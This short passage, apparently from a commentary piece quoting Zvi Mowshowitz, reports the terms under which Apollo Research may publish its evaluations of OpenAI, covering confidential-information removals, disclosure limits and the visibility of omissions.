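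Apollo Research has agreed to more detailed terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI could still withhold a fact, but it would be harder to conceal the omission. Apollo's two reports will be the first test of whether these terms give readers enough information to judge the result.
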